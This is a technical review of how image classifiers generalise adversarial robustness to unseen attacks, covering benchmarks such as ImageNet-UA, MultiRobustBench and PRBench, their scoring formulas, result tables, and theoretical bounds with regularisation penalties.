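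The test of generalisation used five attacks from outside the pool: FGSM, BIM, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack and JSMA, three of them in two versions each. Averaged over these eight tests, the method scored 57.0% on CIFAR-10 and ordinary adversarial training scored 53.4%. The best of the other defences, ARN, scored 56.5%, only 0.5 points below the method. On the full ImageNet, where the test left out JSMA, the method averaged 66.2% and adversarial training averaged 55.3%.

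These numbers are hard to trust as measures of robustness. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 69.9% under PGD but only 64.5% on clean images, and a working attack on the finished model can't make it more accurate. FGSM, which takes a single step, also did far more damage than BIM, which repeats that step many times. Both results suggest that the attacks failed or were made against another network. Zhang and colleagues describe them as direct attacks on the model, but also mention fixed attack images made with the teacher, which would explain the pattern. All five attacks are also forms of pixel noise, so the result is at best evidence about new search procedures, not new types of change. Zhang and colleagues report that the method also did better than its rivals on StAdv and five further attacks.

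### Training across budgets

A family that varies only in budget is much easier to sample from, because one number describes each member. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, train a single network on ℓ∞ attacks with budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels on the 0–255 scale. They draw a budget at random during training, with extra weight on 0, and run PGD within it:

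$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y,\varepsilon)\Big]$$

The network receives ε as an input. A small extra network turns ε into a multiplier and an offset for each channel of the main network's activations:

$$h_\varepsilon=(1+\Gamma(\varepsilon))\odot h+B(\varepsilon)$$

The main network can then share most of what it learns across budgets and make adjustments for each. The extra parts add 4.6% to the number of weights. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at each budget. Its third row gives results from five separate models, each tested only at the budget it was trained on.

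| Training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 8 only | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% | 69.8% |
| Random budgets, ordinary network | 87.6% | 83.8% | 78.6% | 67.0% | 39.2% | 71.2% |
| Five separate models | 95.1% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 74.0% |
| New network, always told 8 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% | 73.1% |
| New network, told the true budget | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% | 74.7% |

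The last row is the least realistic, because attackers don't reveal their budget. The row above it is a fairer test, and it shows a gain of 1.9 percentage points over an ordinary network with random budgets. Always assuming the largest budget seems a sensible default. It lowers accuracy on clean images by 6.5 points, but a network set for no attack scores only 11.7% against a budget of 8.

Hou and Liu also tested the network at budgets it had not trained on, giving it the next larger training budget as its input. It scored 64.0%, 57.6% and 51.4% at budgets of 5, 6 and 7, compared with 60.1%, 54.5% and 48.7% for the best model trained at a single budget. These budgets lie between two that the network had trained on, so the results show that it can interpolate but don't test it against attacks stronger than those used in training.

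The method did worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With the larger of two network designs, it scored 21.8% at a budget of 8, whereas a model trained only at that budget scored 39.6%. Even in the simplest case, where attacks vary only in budget, a single model does not always match the separately trained models it is meant to replace.

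## How is robustness to unseen attacks measured, and how do models score?

A test of robustness to unseen attacks must use attacks that played no part in building the defence. The most direct such test is ImageNet-UA, by Kaufmann and colleagues. It runs eight attacks on ImageNet classifiers and reports the average accuracy over the eight, called UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy).

### The rules of ImageNet-UA

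The test attacks are JPEG, Elastic, Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, Snow and Gabor. Kaufmann and colleagues picked them from their collection of nineteen because they differ from one another and work on models of all sizes. Defenders may use the other eleven to tune a method's settings or to test it more fully. These include Fog, Blur, Whirlpool (which swirls parts of the picture), Klotski (which cuts it into blocks and shifts them) and Prison (which changes only the pixels inside a set of grey bars). A team choosing between two training methods can compare them on Fog and Whirlpool and keep Snow for the final test.

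Each attack has three budgets (10, 15 and 25 for Snow, for example), and the main score uses the middle one:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

where Acc is the accuracy of classifier f under attack A with budget ε_A. This is the formula for unforeseen robustness with a probability of one eighth for each attack. The attacker has full access to the model and takes 80 to 100 gradient steps per image. A smaller version, CIFAR-10-UA, uses the same eight attacks on CIFAR-10, where training is much cheaper.

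Defenders are not allowed to use the eight test attacks at all, which excludes some of the methods for training on many attacks. For example, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tune their models on 21 attacks, including all eight test attacks. A high UA2 for such a model would show that the training worked, but not that the robustness generalises to unseen attacks.

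### Raw accuracy or a comparison with a specialist

The 2019 version of the benchmark had a different score. Kang and colleagues compared each model with a specialist, meaning a model adversarially trained on the test attack itself. For one attack A at six budgets, the score is

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

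The adversarial training accuracy (ATA) is the best accuracy that any specialist reaches at that budget. If a model's six accuracies add up to 120 and the specialists' add up to 300, the UAR is 40. According to OpenAI's 2019 announcement, a score near 100 means that the model does about as well as a defence designed with prior knowledge of the attack. The overall score, mUAR, was the mean UAR over six attacks: ℓ1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

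Dividing by the specialist's accuracy corrects for how hard each attack is. An accuracy of 30% is poor if a specialist gets 80% and very good if a specialist gets 35%. But someone has to train specialists at many budgets before adding an attack to the benchmark, and the score then depends on how well that training went.

UA2 needs no specialists and is easy to read because it is a percentage of images. But some attacks affect the ranking more than others, even though the formula weights them equally. If all models score between 0% and 1% under one attack and between 0% and 50% under another, the second attack has far more effect on the ranking.

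UAR and UA2 use different scales, so a UAR of 40 is not equivalent to a UA2 of 40%. On ImageNet-100, the best mUAR was 50.7 for ℓ2 training and 42.3 for ℓ∞ training, compared with 14.0 for ordinary training. The best model therefore had about half the accuracy of models trained specifically against each attack.

### Scores on ImageNet

The table gives results for eight models at the middle budgets. ResNet-50 is a standard classifier from 2015, and the others are newer and mostly larger. CutMix is a training method that pastes part of one training image into another. The ℓ∞ row shows accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255. This accuracy isn't included in UA2.

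| Attack | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, CutMix | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ (8/255) | ResNet-50, ℓ2 (5) | ConvNeXt-V2-large | ConvNeXt-base, ℓ∞ (4/255) | ViT-base, ℓ∞ (4/255) | DINOv2 ViT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 78.6% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 87.3% | 76.1% | 76.8% | 86.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 0.5% | 38.9% | 34.1% | 0.0% | 58.0% | 57.1% | 15.3% |
| JPEG | 0.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% | 39.7% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 52.6% | 14.3% |
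| Elastic | 4.4% | 17.9% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 39.1% | 23.8% | 26.3% | 42.6% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 15.5% | 23.9% | 19.4% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 47.2% | 39.7% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 2.5% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 21.4% | 12.9% | 13.8% | 17.7% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 2.5% | 8.1% | 46.2% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 6.7% | 5.2% | 9.7% | 15.5% | 9.7% | 11.9% | 17.2% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 3.0% | 15.6% | 15.4% | 4.0% | 30.2% | 27.1% | 14.2% |
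| Gabor | 0.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 23.1% | 12.8% | 19.5% | 29.9% |
| UA2 (average of the eight) | 1.6% | 6.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% | 19.2% | 22.3% | 25.8% | 27.7% |

The best model, DINOv2, labels just over a quarter of attacked images correctly, while people labelled about 91% of such images correctly. DINOv2 had no adversarial training. It learned general visual features from a very large collection of unlabelled images.

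Robustness to pixel noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fairly good score. ConvNeXt-V2-large has 0% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack but a UA2 of 19.2%, whereas the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 has 38.9% accuracy under that attack and a UA2 of 10.0%. The two networks also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't show that adversarial training is the worse method. Adversarial training clearly helps when the design stays the same, as ℓ2 training raised the ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 13.9%.

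Stronger adversarial training has diminishing returns. As the ℓ2 budget rose from 1 to 3 to 5, the ResNet-50's UA2 score rose from 6.4% to 12.2% to 13.9%, while its clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 62.8% to 56.1%. Raising the budget from 3 to 5 increased UA2 by 1.7 percentage points but reduced clean accuracy by 6.7 points.

Ordinary progress in computer vision has raised scores without this loss. ConvNeXt-V2 differs from ConvNeXt-V1 mainly by adding self-supervised pretraining (learning from images without labels) and a new normalisation layer. With about 198 million weights each, V1 scored 10.6% and V2 scored 19.1%, and V2 was also more accurate on clean images. Larger versions of V2 do better, but the gains shrink with each increase in size.

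### Scores for defences meant to generalise

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested several special training methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 to save computation. Scores from the two datasets aren't comparable with each other or with those in the previous table.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PixMix alone | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ (8/255) | 84.3% | 41.4% |
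| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ (8/255) with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Meta Noise Generator | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ (4/255), 50 million generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ∞ (8/255) | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2 (4800/255) | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual adversarial training | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | The same with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

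PixMix mixes training images with fractals and other intricate pictures. It does little by itself, but combining it with ℓ∞ training raised both UA2 and clean accuracy. The gain in UA2 was larger at the smaller ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, where UA2 rose from 37.3% to 45.1%. Part of the benefit may come from PixMix's resemblance to the Wood and Kaleidoscope attacks, which also lay patterns over an image.

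Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) scored only slightly higher than ℓ2 training. The paper's main text compares PAT's 26.2% with a baseline of 22.6%, but the full results include an ℓ2 model at 25.0%, which reduces the gain to 1.2 percentage points. PAT was also more accurate than that ℓ2 model on clean images. Variation regularisation, which penalises a model for responding differently across altered versions of an image, added another 3.3 points but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

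Madaan and colleagues report in their main text that their Meta Noise Generator scores 51.1%, up from 21.4% for the best ℓp-trained model, but this overstates the gain. The 21.4% is from an ℓ2-trained model, and the same comparison includes an ℓ∞-trained model that scores 39.8%. Another ℓ2-trained model of the same design scores 45.8% elsewhere in the paper. The lead over standard adversarial training is therefore about 5 to 11 points.

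Extra training data may explain some of that lead. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a second benchmark, lists two versions of Madaan and colleagues' model, with clean accuracies of 88.87% with extra data and 81.45% without it. The model with 88.9% in the table therefore probably used extra data. Ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training reach 51.2% and 51.5% when given 50 million generated images. On this evidence, the noise generator has no clear advantage over adversarial training with plenty of data.

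In 2025, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested an ℓ2-trained CIFAR-10 model that averaged 49.6% over the same eight attacks. If the budgets match, this would be just below the best scores here.

### What eight attacks can show

UA2 is meant to say something about attacks that nobody has tried yet. Suppose the eight attacks were random draws from a large family. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50's eight scores have a mean of 13.9 and a standard deviation of 12.2, so a 95% confidence interval for its average over the whole family would be

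$$13.9\pm 2.36\times\frac{12.2}{\sqrt 8}\approx 13.9\pm 10.2$$

or about 4% to 24%. The factor 2.36 comes from the t-distribution, which allows for having only eight values. Testing more images would hardly narrow this interval, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of attacks. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds, UA2 varied by only 0.04 to 0.1 percentage points, but the attacks were the same every time.

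Even the wide interval assumes that the eight attacks represent a defined family, which they don't, because Kaufmann and colleagues chose them by hand. All eight also use a differentiable function with a norm limit on its hidden variables, and none of them changes the camera angle or puts a sticker on the object. Failure under a single attack, such as Snow, is enough to show that a model isn't robust in general, but a model that withstands all eight might still fail under a different one.

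Comparing two models is easier than estimating one model's robustness, since both face the same attacks, but the size of the gap still matters. The ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 beats the ℓ∞-trained one by 3.9 points on average, and Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline. This whole lead comes from the JPEG attack, where the difference is 32.8 points. Without JPEG, the averages are 10.2% for ℓ2 training and 10.4% for ℓ∞.

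DINOv2's first place is similarly fragile. Without Kaleidoscope, its average falls to 25.1%, below the 28.3% of the ℓ∞-trained ViT-base. But its lead over the ordinary ResNet-50 doesn't depend on any single attack, because it is at least 14 points ahead under all eight.

### Test attacks that resemble training attacks

An attack left out of training can still closely resemble one that was included. The most likely example in ImageNet-UA is the JPEG attack. JPEG represents an image as wave patterns, and converting between these and pixels preserves ℓ2 length, apart from rounding and changes of scale and colour format. Limiting how much the attack changes the wave patterns therefore also roughly limits the ℓ2 size of the change in pixels, which would explain why ℓ2 training helps so much against this attack.

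The scores fit this explanation. ConvNeXt-V2-large and the ordinary ResNet-50 have 0.0% accuracy under both ℓ∞ noise and JPEG, while the adversarially trained ViT-base scores 57.1% and 52.6%, respectively. JPEG seems to measure mostly robustness to small changes throughout the image, which models learn from ℓp training. Kaleidoscope is probably a better test of these models' robustness to unseen attacks, and the two adversarially trained ResNet-50s score below 1% on it.

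Attacks resemble each other to varying degrees, so no rule about which attacks a defender may use can settle whether the test attacks are unseen. Publishing the test attacks also lets researchers try many methods and report the one with the highest UA2, which fits their choice to those attacks even if no model trained on them. The eleven spare attacks make this avoidable, but only if researchers tune on them and run the test attacks once.

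### Searches that flatter a defence

A high score may also mean that the attack searched badly. Kaufmann and colleagues found a clear example in their best model, DINOv2, which scored 16.7%, 15.3% and 14.4% under ℓ∞ PGD at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Quadrupling the budget should have reduced accuracy far more. When they tried two attacks from AutoAttack, the first reduced accuracy to 1% or less at every budget, and the two together reduced it to 0.0%. The same two attacks reduced the accuracy of an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255.

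The eight test attacks also use PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may be too high as well. Its 14.3% on JPEG is especially doubtful because it is close to the 15.3% on ℓ∞ noise, which disappeared under a better search. The stronger attacks work on pixel noise, and adapting them to Snow or Wood would take new code.

For pixel noise, researchers can now measure how well an attack searches for changes that fool the model. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives each attack the same number of passes through the model and records the model's remaining accuracy at every perturbation budget. It then finds the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each budget and scores each attack by how close it comes to those values.

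*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by combining attacks. Some attacks succeed on images where others fail, so the method divides a fixed amount of computation among several attacks and keeps the smallest successful change for each image. On 13 models not used to design the combination, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 under ℓ2 limits and on 10 under ℓ∞ limits, judged over the whole range of budgets. Scores are still measured against the best known attack, so a better one could lower them all.

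Scionis and colleagues also found that a ranking at one budget may not hold at another. As the ℓ2 budget varied, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Their alternative score uses the whole curve of accuracy against budget. For each image, they record the largest change that any model in the pool withstands. They then draw the curve for a hypothetical model that matches the best result on every image. A model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the hypothetical model's curve. UA2 uses several attacks but fixes one budget for each.

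### Average and worst-case scores

MultiRobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models at many budgets. Dai and colleagues evaluated 16 defences under nine types of attack: ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, ReColor, StAdv, Elastic, two versions of JPEG, and attacks bounded by LPIPS distance. Each type comes at 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks. The main measure, the competitiveness ratio (CR), compares a model with specialists, as UAR does, but takes the ratio separately for each attack and strength:

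$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{100}{n}\sum_{A}\frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,A)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(A)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}=100\times\min_A\frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,A)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(A)}$$

Here acc*(A) is the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained on attack A. The average and the minimum also include the case with no attack.

Taking ratios before averaging gives more weight to strong attacks. Suppose specialists score 80% at a small budget and 10% at a large one, and a model scores 60% and 0%. The UAR is 100 × 60/90, or about 67. The average CR is the mean of 75 and 0, or 37.5, because the failure at the large budget counts as much as the partial success at the small one.

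The best average CR was 67.8, for the version of Madaan and colleagues' model with extra data. The best worst-case CR was 3.3, for PAT with variation regularisation, meaning that the model had 3.3% of the specialist's accuracy under the worst of the 180 attacks. Dai and colleagues' position paper later called this 3.3% robustness, but the model's actual accuracy under that attack must be below 3.3% unless the specialist was perfect. Random guessing would get 10%, and all 16 defences did worse than that under at least one attack. The attack that gave PAT its lowest score can be resisted, since the specialist was about thirty times more accurate against it.

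The average includes some attacks similar to those used in training. Madaan and colleagues' model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, which are three of the nine attack types. Dai and colleagues count only 8.8% of the test attacks as seen, because the model trained at limited strengths, but a slightly stronger version of the same noise is hardly a new kind of attack. Elastic and StAdv, the two attacks that move pixels, were generally the hardest. Averaged over the 20 strengths, no defence had a CR above 38.5 on Elastic or 50.4 on StAdv.

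The average and the worst case can also move in opposite directions. When Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with PAT for longer, its average CR generally rose but its worst-case CR fell, because it got worse on Elastic. In a test with somewhat weaker attacks, adding a million synthetic training images raised the average to 69.1 but left the worst case about the same. Smaller ResNets mostly did better than larger ones, unlike the ConvNeXt models on ImageNet-UA, so bigger networks don't reliably generalise better.

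Worst-case scores near zero are too close together to rank defences. The top three models scored 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47. When Dai and colleagues instead divided each model's lowest accuracy by the specialists' lowest accuracy, the same three models ranked highest, but in reverse order.

A further measure, the stability constant, is meant to show whether accuracy drops suddenly outside the training attacks. It pairs each training attack with the test attacks whose difficulty, measured by the specialist's error, is within 3 percentage points of its own. For each pair, it divides the difference in the model's accuracy by the difference in difficulty, and the constant is the largest of these ratios. PAT has a constant of 5,823. A 58.23-point drop in accuracy between two attacks whose difficulty differs by 0.01 points would give this number. A large constant does indicate a sudden drop, but its exact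 size is not very informative, because such a small difference in difficulty could easily be due to chance.

Newer methods have not clearly beaten the 2023 results. Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, from 2025, has a lower average CR than Madaan and colleagues' model trained without extra data.

### Random changes within a set

UA2 picks the attack without regard to the model but then searches for the worst image that the attack can make. Probabilistic robustness picks the image at random as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an input x as the probability that the model is still correct after a random change δ:

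$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma)=\Pr_{\delta\sim\mathcal P}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

where γ is the budget and 𝒫 is a distribution over changes within it, such as uniform noise on every pixel. If 1% of the changes fool the model, its probabilistic robustness on that input is 99%. Its worst-case accuracy is zero, provided that the attacker finds one of them.

PRBench covers 229 models on seven datasets. The table shows a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in five ways. The noise columns give the average probability that a prediction stays correct under uniform noise at three budgets. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the smallest budget, 0.03, is about 8/255.

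| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise, 0.03 | Noise, 0.08 | Noise, 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 76.2% | 47.1% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 90.9% | 70.5% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 87.8% | 68.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 95.5% |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.9% |

CVaR training draws several random changes for each image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. AT-PR searches for a successful attack surrounded by as many other successful attacks as possible, and trains on it. AT-PR takes more than five times as long as PGD training.

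The ordinary model has nearly perfect accuracy under small random noise but zero accuracy under attack. Harmful changes are rare, but a gradient search finds them easily. A weak search can also make a defence look more robust than it is. The model trained with CVaR scored 41.8% against ten steps of PGD and 33.5% against twenty, but 0.0% against AutoAttack.

PGD training gave high probabilistic robustness without using random noise, and it did better than noise training even on the type of noise used in noise training. Under Gaussian noise at a budget of 0.12, the PGD-trained model had a 91.5% probability of staying correct, compared with 70.5% for a model trained on Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use. However, these tests all use pixel noise, so they show generalisation to a new distribution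 over familiar changes, not to new kinds of change such as warps or snow.

Probabilistic robustness is a better measure for accidental changes, such as sensor noise, than for attacks, because an attacker can target a classifier's weaknesses and keep trying. If 2% of random changes to an image fool a model, an attacker who tries 100 independent random changes has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, even without computing any gradients.

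The noise columns also leave out images that the model got wrong without noise, which favours models with low clean accuracy. Multiplying each score by the model's clean accuracy gives a rough share of all test images that it gets right under noise. At a budget of 0.03, this is about 93% for the ordinary model and 84% for the PGD-trained one. At 0.08, the PGD-trained model does better, with about 82% against 72%.

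Kaufmann and colleagues ran a similar comparison on ImageNet, using their own attacks with random hidden variables and no search. The ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% and the ℓ2-trained one 43.2%. With search, the scores fell to 1.6% and 13.9%. A benchmark that only added random snow and noise to its images would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order for anyone facing an attacker.

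## Why does robustness carry over to new attacks, and does it survive retraining on them?

A classifier trained on ℓ2 attacks can resist the Wood attack fairly well but fail almost completely under StAdv, even though its training included neither. Two theorems relate such differences to how much each attack can change the numbers a network computes from an image. An attack that changes these numbers only slightly has little effect on the loss. The theorems also suggest penalties to add during training. Researchers have tested these penalties on unseen attacks and on models retrained whenever a new attack appears.

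### The spread of a model's features

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, consider a defender who trains on a source set S(x) and an attacker who uses a larger target set T(x) that contains it. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a top-level classifier g, which turns that list into an answer. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is the greatest distance between the features of any two images in the set, averaged over the data:

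$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{u,v\in N(x)}\lVert h(u)-h(v)\rVert_2\Big]$$

Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. The bound is

$$L_T-L_S\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The reasoning is short. S(x) lies inside T(x), so the worst image in each set belongs to T(x), and the features of these two images can't be further apart than the greatest distance within T(x). Multiplying that distance by σ limits the difference in output, and multiplying by ρ limits the difference in loss.

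The difficulty is that the bound uses the variation over T, which the defender doesn't know. The defender can only estimate the variation over S. To connect the two, Dai and colleagues assume an expansion function s, which satisfies

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor that the network could learn, and which shrinks to zero as its input does. If such a function exists, pushing the variation over S towards zero also pushes the variation over T towards zero, even though nobody has measured T.

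Whether an expansion function exists depends on the attacks and the network. If h is linear and both sets are ℓ2 balls, doubling the budget exactly doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v works. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function also exists when T adds a second ℓp ball to the first, provided that h is linear and doesn't stretch some directions far more than others. But if S(x) contains only the original image, the variation over S is zero for every network, while the variation over T can be large. In that case, no expansion function exists in general, so this argument gives no guarantee for a model trained only on clean images.

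There is no proof either way for neural networks. Dai and colleagues measured the variation of 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18, taken from 15 training runs. In four pairings of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sets, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This is encouraging for pixel noise, but none of the pairings included a warp or a change of colour, and a network that reacts weakly to noise might still react strongly to a warp.

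### A bound for any two attacks

Most new attacks don't allow every change that the old ones do. A smooth warp can't add speckle to a plain wall, for example, and a small ℓ2 ball excludes most warps. The 2022 experiments avoid this problem by letting the attacker use either the training attack or the new one, so the target set always contains the source set.

In 2025, Dai and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't need one set to contain the other. Here h(x) stands for the logits, the scores for each class that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities. For attack j with perturbation set S_j, let

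$$r_j(x)=\max_{x'\in S_j(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

be the furthest that the attack can move the logits of image x. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues call the average of this distance the attack's radius. If L₁ is the larger of the two worst-case losses, then with probability at least 1 − p over a random sample of n images,

$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;M_1\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(r_1(x_i)+r_2(x_i)\big)+D,\qquad D=M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2n}}$$

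The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and M₂ and changes by at most M₁ per unit change in the logits. It also assumes that the images are drawn independently from the data distribution after the model is fixed, which rules out the model's training images.

The proof first gets D from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. It then bounds the difference in loss on each image by M₁ times the distance between the two attacked images' logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of the distances from each set of logits to the clean image's logits, which is at most r₁ + r₂.

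Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, has M₁ = √2. If one attack moves the logits by 0.1 on average and the other by 0.3, the first term is √2 × 0.4, or about 0.57. For comparison, a model that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. The sampling term is small by comparison. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 images and p = 5%, the formula gives D ≈ 0.014. (The proof treats the difference between two such losses as having a range of 1, but it can run from −1 to 1, so D should be twice as large. This doesn't affect the argument.)

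Neither of the most familiar losses easily meets both assumptions. Cross-entropy changes gradually but has no fixed upper limit. The error used to calculate accuracy, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, has a limit but jumps when the top class changes between right and wrong, so it has no finite M₁. The theorem therefore doesn't translate directly into percentage points of accuracy.

A corollary puts almost the same limit on the gap between the clean loss and the union loss, which takes the worse of the two attacks on each image. Dai and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an ℓ2-trained model on StAdv for 25 epochs. The gap grew as the two attacks' combined effect on the logits grew, and penalising that effect kept both it and the gap lower throughout fine-tuning.

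Neither bound gives a guarantee for an attack that nobody has measured. Evaluating the 2025 bound for a new attack requires finding its radius, and anyone who has the attack to do that can measure the model's accuracy directly. Training can shrink r₁ for a known attack, but r₂ may stay large unless the two attacks move the logits in related ways. Even for a known attack, a gradient search finds a large movement that may not be the largest, so an estimated bound may be too low.

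The bounds also limit only the gap between losses, not the losses themselves. A model that gives every image the same scores is useless, yet it has a radius of zero under every attack. Some loss of clean accuracy is therefore unsurprising when training shrinks these distances. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal warn that their 2022 bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under an unseen attack.

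### Turning the bounds into penalties

Each penalty adds a term R, with strength λ, to adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}L(\theta,x',y_i)+\lambda R(x_i)\Big]$$

Variation regularisation (VR), from the 2022 paper, penalises the distance between the two attacked versions of an image that the model treats most differently. Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR), from the 2025 paper, measures from the original image instead:

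$$R_{\mathrm{VR}}(x)=\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2,\qquad R_{\mathrm{ALR}}(x)=\max_{x'\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

The VR penalty is between one and two times the ALR penalty, by the triangle inequality, so the two have similar effects on a model. The "ℓ2" in ALR refers to distance between logits and doesn't restrict the type of attack, which can be a warp or a change of colour. The 2025 experiments approximate both maxima with a single gradient step to save time.

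Two cheaper versions skip the search and add random noise z to the image:

$$R_{\mathrm{noise}}(x)=\|h(x+z)-h(x)\|_2$$

Uniform regularisation (UR) draws z from a uniform distribution, and Gaussian regularisation (GR) draws it from a normal distribution.

The 2022 experiments on VR used ResNet-18 networks on three datasets, including ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The union accuracy in the table covers the training attack, stronger ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, StAdv and ReColor.

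| Dataset | Training attack | Clean | Clean, with VR | Union | Union, with VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 88.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 82.8% | 72.9% | 2.5% | 12.6% |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 88.9% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| ImageNette | ℓ∞ | 80.6% | 78.0% | 25.7% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 60.9% | 51.5% | 0.4% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 54.9% | 49.0% | 2.4% | 3.5% |

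VR raised union accuracy and lowered clean accuracy in every row. Accuracy under the training attack rose slightly in five of the six cases, so the wider robustness reduced accuracy mainly on clean images. The size of this reduction varied a lot. The ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model lost 9.9 percentage points of clean accuracy and gained 10.1 points of union accuracy, while the ℓ2-trained one lost 3.3 and gained 11.4.

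Dai and colleagues also added VR to perceptual adversarial training. At the larger of two training budgets, accuracy under LPA, the strongest perceptual attack, rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, with no loss of clean accuracy, but union accuracy over ℓ∞, ℓ2, StAdv and ReColor rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. At half that budget, union accuracy rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, mostly because accuracy under StAdv improved, while accuracy under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks fell by about 7 points each. A large gain in robustness to a wide set of changes doesn't always help against the particular attacks the set was supposed to cover.

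### The effect over twelve attacks

The 2025 paper compares all four penalties on CIFAR-10, using the twelve attacks from the first section's opening table. Each model trained on only one attack.

| Training attack | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | StAdv | ReColor | Average of twelve | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | None | 91.1% | 70.0% | 0.8% | 33.7% | 44.3% | 0.1% |
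| ℓ2 | VR | 90.0% | 70.4% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 48.9% | 5.4% |
| ℓ2 | ALR | 89.6% | 70.3% | 17.4% | 51.0% | 48.9% | 5.9% |
| ℓ2 | UR | 88.3% | 66.7% | 26.2% | 60.2% | 49.2% | 6.2% |
| ℓ2 | GR | 86.9% | 68.2% | 16.5% | 58.3% | 49.3% | 4.2% |
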